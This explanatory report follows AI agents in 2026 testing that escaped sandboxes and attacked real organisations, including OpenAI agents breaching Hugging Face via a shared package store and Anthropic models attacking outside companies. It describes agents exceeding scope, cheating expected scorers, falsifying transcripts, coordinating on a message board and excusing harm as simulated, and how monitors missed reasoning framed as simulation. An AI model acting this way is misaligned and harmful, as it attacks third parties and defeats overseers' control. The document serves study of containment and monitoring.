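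The effect was probably small in part because hacking draws on general abilities. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to strong programming and reasoning, and a model that keeps those abilities can probably work out much of what Moonshot removed. Removing more of the hacking skill might therefore make the model worse at ordinary programming.

Removing training data makes a model less capable of one kind of harm wherever it runs, including inside Moonshot, but it doesn't limit what the model can reach or change its goals. A misaligned copy would lack the skill just as a criminal's copy would, so in principle this covers the internal use that Project Glasswing does not. Defenders lose the skill too, and Moonshot cannot restore it for verified users alone, because anyone can share an open-weight model.

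Someone with the weights can also train the skill back in. This probably takes more work than removing a model's trained refusals, because they have to collect training material first. A user who is satisfied with the 81% version doesn't need to do any of this work.

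## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach

A restricted release does not limit how the developer uses a model. In July 2026, AI agents got out of the sandbox where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was behind most of the breach. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

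### What the sandbox allowed

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own sandbox, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line and Python. In the test that led to the breach, agents had no direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave every sandbox access to OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package store from JFrog that fetched packages from the internet for the agents. Many runs used the same Artifactory login.

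OpenAI chose this design to reduce direct contact with the outside and to make installation more reliable. With this design, thousands of separate sandboxes also shared one service that agents could write to and that could reach the internet. Lampson had said that a customer must be able to trust this kind of unconfined service.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

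### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package store, but left a file there. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

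Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. The shared login let them all read and write, so they did not have to exploit anything. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who later ran the security response did not learn how significant these observations were.

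On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw and gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service late on July 4.

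On July 5, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline. Over two days they removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. As a side effect, rebuilding the store erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

These repairs fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but didn't undo what the agents had learned. OpenAI notes that the internal model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet existed. A weak boundary during training can therefore raise *a* in the breach formula as well as *b*, and repairing the boundary doesn't bring *a* back down.

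### The intrusion

On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet by exploiting another previously unknown flaw in the store. They also found a new way to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

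On July 9, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base with better internet access. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed publicly online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined these credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on its servers.

The agents went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into public datasets.

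A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, before anyone at OpenAI had connected its tests to an attack on another company.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on. Staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

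This was a drawback of segmented deployment. Hugging Face was a legitimate defender during an emergency, but it lacked the verified access that would have reduced refusals. OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme afterwards.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert about unusual use of the package store's credentials led to a separate investigation. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging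 Face's servers.

### What the agents were trying to do

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym and said the models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and found a stranger motive.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned". From then on, much of the agents' work went into fooling the scorer they expected, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had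 no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, 66 as interested in general access or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but they fit the messages on the board.

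OpenAI's review suggests that some of this behaviour came from earlier training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It copied the hidden original and earned a high reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, using an interface with no such setting. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which models were allowed to work together.

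Impossible tasks were another cause. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be possible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

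OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and it let some agents reason far more than its products allow. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. These findings come from a review of past records, so they cannot establish how much each cause contributed. They are consistent with each other, because an agent that rarely gives up will eventually try things nobody intended if it cannot do its task.

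### Agents that objected

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that only the target server was authorised, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that recognised it as hacking and decided against it. Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, so it had some limits, though they were inconsistent.

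Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report. A reporting channel might have helped a little, though few agents showed interest in looking for one.

The agents falsified their transcripts mostly to fool the scorer, and they rarely reasoned about misleading people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where agents wrote harmless-looking descriptions for malicious changes. The rarity of such reasoning is some evidence against a hidden plan to escape human control, and weaker evidence that the agents would have behaved well if deceiving a person had helped them pass.

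The investigation covered only July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators could not run new experiments on the internal model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents look better than they were.

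### Two safeguards that were missing

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the instructions a model receives before it starts work) from OpenAI's products. Its research tests had used a lighter, more generic harness and system prompt.

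With the starting values in the breach formula, a hundredfold cut in *a* lowers the chance of at least one breach from 63% to about 1%. But OpenAI's test measured what the model tended to do, not whether a boundary would stop it, so the result doesn't show that access limits work. It also doesn't show that the model had acquired better goals, since changing the prompt and the surrounding software (the harness) involves no new training. Because OpenAI changed the prompt and harness together, the test cannot separate their effects.

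The experiments also warrant caution because OpenAI calls them preliminary, and its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. ExploitGym's instructions already required the agents in the incident to use only the specified flaw, and the agents spent days trying to get around that rule. Better instructions might have prevented many of the attempts, but a boundary has to stop the agents that ignore them.

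The other missing safeguard was a monitor of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, although it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, even while they were falsifying commands, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

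Paging responders earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the alert. The June 27 alert had already led them to the message board, and they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule may matter as much as the better monitor, because responders no longer have to be confident that something is wrong before they stop a run.

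### Bad engineering or misaligned models

Some security experts blamed the people who set up the test. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the model "was doing what it was asked", and the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward took a similar view. OpenAI had told its models to hack, removed some of their safeguards and connected them to a service with unknown flaws.

The models were not doing what OpenAI had asked, which counts against this reading. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended flaw, and they found no agent that decided attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat.

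OpenAI accepts that the behaviour was misaligned, but calls the circumstances an outlier because impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. This is only partly convincing, since the same habits had appeared in May on tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein file. People will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, usually without knowing it.

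Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Others have taken comfort from the limited damage, but Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the first case of a danger is often mild. He compares this one to the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. He also doubts that the story was marketing, because OpenAI would be unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training.

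The breach shows that these models would knowingly exceed their instructions to pass a test. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's best alignment methods fail, because OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model. The investigators believe it was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with any request.

Both readings identify a real cause, since a secure package store would have contained the misaligned agents and well-behaved agents would have stayed inside the flawed sandbox. Neither explains why the problem lasted as long as it did. OpenAI's staff saw parts of it in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, before anything had happened to Hugging Face, but nobody connected them.

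### How separate runs became one attack

In the simple risk model, each run succeeds or fails independently. OpenAI had also designed the tests to keep runs independent, but the message board let one agent continue from where another had stopped. The agent that found the credentials also found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it for the other agents, and a third then ran commands on the servers.

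Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in takes three discoveries and each run has a one in 1,000 chance of making any particular one. A run working alone has a one in a billion chance of making all three. If 1,200 runs are isolated from one another, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 830,000.

If the runs share everything, each discovery has to happen only once. The chance that at least one of 1,200 runs makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. The chance that they make all three is 0.70 cubed, or about 34%. Real agents will do worse, because they don't read every message and often need one discovery before they can attempt the next. Even so, sharing can turn a negligible risk into a serious one without any single agent becoming more capable.

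The board also preserved what agents knew after their runs ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the store. Capping each run's computing time therefore does little to limit a group of agents that can save its progress.

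Sharing also changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and continued. For risky experiments on the scorer, coordinating agents recruited others that were close to the end of their budgets. They pressed one reluctant agent to give up its remaining chance, arguing that the results would "save hundreds". Agents that cared only about their own score would have had little reason to agree, although many that agreed believed they had already failed.

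Runs can affect one another in these ways, so keeping them apart is a separate access limit, and a developer has to test it independently of the barrier to the internet.

OpenAI's second repair also left agents less to exploit than its first. In early July, OpenAI fixed the known flaws but kept the store, and agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. After July 20, it removed the store from the sandboxes and at first blocked all outgoing connections, then rebuilt the research environment. Removing the store took away a convenient source of software, but it also removed the store's flaws, including any that nobody had found yet.

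## Anthropic's tests that were left open to the internet

Some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies from a test environment with an open internet connection that nobody had noticed. They didn't have to get past any barrier, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws in a package store to reach Hugging Face. For Anthropic's models, *b* in the breach formula was 1, so the outcome depended on how the models behaved.

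### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents in its own tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Many of the other runs may have had no internet connection, so six in 141,006 is not the models' rate of misbehaviour.

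The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

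All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had left off the classifiers its products use to block hacking, in order to measure the models' full ability. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that the models did not "escape".

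| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's service stopped responding |
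| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No known fault | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

In three of the four cases, the model looked elsewhere after the intended route failed. OpenAI's agents had also cheated when their tasks were impossible. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work because of a fault in the harness. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run several times from the point where its target disappeared, with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time. An exit like this takes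 very little effort to provide, and it lowers *a* without retraining the model or adding a barrier.

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had said they believed they were in a simulation, and the prompt had given them reason to believe it. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

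The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. It needed an account to publish its package, and it tried to get one for most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

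Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the items to be likely signs of a real system. The original model had clearly treated its evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs but rarely did so during its task.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger hints that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as without the hints. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, though the model still looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of those replays.

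Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It said the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

These results suggest that a clear instruction would have helped, but another experiment found that an instruction can quickly lose its effect. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had read the reminder three turns earlier. The incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. The replays may exaggerate the problem, because each one started with a record of misbehaviour that the model could continue.

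The internal model stopped, which Anthropic saw in July as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. This now looks less reassuring, because in replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, hid evidence or worked with other agents. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found weak hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own claim to be in a simulation. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, there was an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because the tool it used can produce false explanations.

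### A UK test with deliberate access

The Next Web argues that the supply chain for evaluations was at fault, since one vendor built all four tests. That explains the open connection, but an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes it a weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a hacking test in which AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. As in Anthropic's tests, the developers' hacking classifiers were off.

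AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

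In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. It adds that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

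Anthropic had told its models there was no internet, which gave them some grounds for treating everything they found as part of the exercise. That excuse is weaker when internet access is deliberate, but it may still apply, because AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Faulty prompts had also led agents in some runs to believe no permitted solution existed, but agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

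AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the extra risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The agents could probably have got most of the tools they needed from a short list of download sites. AISI now plans controls of this kind for its hacking tests, as well as live monitoring. Its general security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, whereas Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

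### The same exposure with different models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. An automated auditor simulates the environment and gives each model the same kind of opportunity to do harm. One scenario is a capture-the-flag task that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic ran it 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario is an ordinary programming task that a model cannot finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

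| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs per model, chance could move the capture-the-flag figures by six to eight percentage points in either direction. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is much too large to be luck. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are indistinguishable on these figures. Since the models had similar opportunities, most of the gap must come from the models themselves. This is good evidence that training can change how much harm a model does when nothing physically stops it.

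*a* is about 2.5 times lower for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. But if Mythos 5.1 behaved on an open network as it did in the simulation, there would still be about an 86% chance that at least one of five runs would be severely harmful. A boundary that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would reduce even Mythos 5's rate of severely harmful runs from 82% to less than 1%. Anthropic believed it had a boundary at least that good, but found that it didn't when it checked.

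The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise outside tests. A more serious problem is that a model is correct when it says the environment is simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said the environment was fake.

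The newer models concluded less often that nothing was real, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. The lower rates therefore reflect changes in both how a model judges its surroundings and what it will do once it thinks nothing is real. The comparison measures behaviour under equal exposure, which is not quite the same as measuring goals.

The older models are a further reason for caution. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than either of the newest models, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. The newer models' progress is also uneven. Opus 5 held back every time when Anthropic placed it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, but hardly ever when placed where the internal model had begun attacking its neighbours.

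### Flawed training tasks and their repair

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is a major source of this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this idea, in which researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments (practice tasks) that were known to be flawed. Models had already cheated in some of them, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

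The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to cause harm to do so. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and external systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons because doing so would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. The researchers had made the hacking easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. Before the extra training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, which is convincing evidence that the training caused the behaviour. But training on 80 flawed environments is far more concentrated than normal training, and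 another language model simulated every response from the outside world. The result shows that reward hacking can produce this behaviour, but not how much of the real incidents it explains.

Anthropic had started cleaning up its training environments months before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. By spring, it was making new environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

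In April Anthropic stopped anyone from adding or changing production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the teams responsible for each environment tested and fixed their work. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work. Anthropic returned each one to use only after repairing it. This approach is aimed at a model's goals, much as patching a sandbox is aimed at limiting its reach, and it required both the repairs and the month-long freeze.

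The repair was incomplete because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments went undetected. Mythos 5, released in June, had the worst record of any production model. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, mostly in faulty tasks that involved operating a computer. It was right about the surroundings in those cases, which may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The habit became less common during training, and Anthropic has not found a definite root cause.

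Anthropic had also released Mythos 5 without a possible remedy, a set of training environments built specifically to teach a model its boundaries. Some of them, for instance, made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made a model lazy.

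Anthropic now calls its decision to drop this training a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of alignment environments. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. People switch off permission prompts because the prompts slow their work down, and Anthropic dropped the training for a similar reason. Safety measures aimed at a model's goals can also come under the same pressure as limits on its access.

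Changing what a model learns from cheating would take less work than fixing every environment. *Emergent misalignment* is misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow bad habit to unrelated situations, and it might be prevented if the model believes that cheating in training is compatible with being well aligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking this way. The models then practised on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which encouraged cheating. The documents did not prevent the misalignment. The experiment was small, with four training runs using the documents, but its result favours the slower method of removing the opportunities to cheat.

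### Why the audits missed it

Anthropic audits every model for misalignment before release, but those audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns. It expects other gaps to remain because there are so many situations in which a model might misbehave.

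Test results are also harder to trust when the model recognises the test. In its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to report full results for one set of extreme scenarios. The model had often said in all three scenarios that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust that its behaviour there showed what it would do in a real emergency.

The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. The 2026 incidents suggest that it can also behave worse, since Mythos 5 did harmful things and excused them by saying that nothing around it was real. Tests can therefore mislead developers in two ways, because a model that behaves well may be performing, and one that behaves badly may have correctly concluded that nobody will get hurt. More realistic tests should reduce both errors, but these incidents began with tests that were connected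 to real systems.

Monitors do not remove the problem, because a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic ran its existing safeguards on transcripts of the first three incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor classified the actions as harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from its classifier.

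For the internal research model, though, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because the internal model's attack looked like a normal exercise. Anthropic says the live monitors it built after the incidents catch this behaviour reliably. They will need testing on incidents their designers have not seen.

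An access limit is easier to check than a model's goals. A tester can try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox, and if the site loads, the sandbox isn't sealed. Anthropic and Irregular could have done this before any of the runs. It would have revealed an open connection, though not an unknown flaw of the kind OpenAI's agents used.

### What the repairs cost

Anthropic made a large security effort before the July disclosures. In early April it decided that its defences were not keeping up with its own use of agents and the growing value of its models to attackers. Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

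As part of this effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The same setting in Irregular's test environment would probably have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Test environments had seemed low-risk because they held no sensitive data, but an agent could still attack other systems from inside one.

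After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Both had resumed by August 31. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August, pending manual review or a better monitor. These pauses hurt safety as well as business, because developers use hacking tests to learn what a new model can do.

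Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, allowing a connection only to the model itself, and to check before each evaluation that the test is isolated. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Prompts should include "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false. A model that has read it can take a working connection as proof that the internet is fake.

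### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents, which it had found in a review that began in July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved killing, where the police were asking for information. It filled in the form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

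The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data that the owners charged for.

Anthropic's instructions for the web task forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to avoid this weakness in lists of forbidden actions. A browser tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip, but the model could not then have practised filling in forms. A rate limit would not have prevented it, since one submission was enough. Better alignment could have, because a model shouldn't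 need a specific rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. Haiku 4.5 was a small model about a year old, so the harm did not depend on unusual skill.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and admits that alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and operating a computer. Anthropic sells these skills, and its customers use them on the live internet.

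Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This goes further than the August rules, which covered hacking tests. Some of the exposure remains, because the suspension does not cover the company's other internal use of Claude, where some of the incidents described in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) occurred. The suspension also makes web skills harder to measure, since a test of web research needs pages to search. OpenAI dealt with this problem by building an offline copy of part of the web.

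## OpenAI's offline training environment

OpenAI made the offline copy of the web as part of rebuilding the research systems where it trains and tests its strongest models. The rebuild took place between August and November 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, a model in these systems may not have finished its safety and alignment training. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on limiting what the model can reach.

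### Stored web pages

To train models to search the web for users, OpenAI saves and indexes large numbers of real web pages for the models to search and browse. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses stored pages in all RL training of its most capable models. The models can also run code and operate a computer, with tools and files that depend on the task. Agents that are supposed to cooperate can share certain resources, but OpenAI keeps everything else separate.

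Stored pages also make monitoring easier. An agent with live access routinely contacts outside sites, so a monitor has to pick out the few harmful requests. If the pages are stored inside the environment, an ordinary task needs no outside contact, and any attempt to reach an outside site is suspicious.

Researchers had used offline websites before, mostly for testing. The WebArena benchmark, for example, has working copies of an online shop and a discussion forum. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI considers offline training necessary given the current state of security and alignment research. The company plans to keep training offline until it has stronger protections.

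### Virtual machines and network blocks

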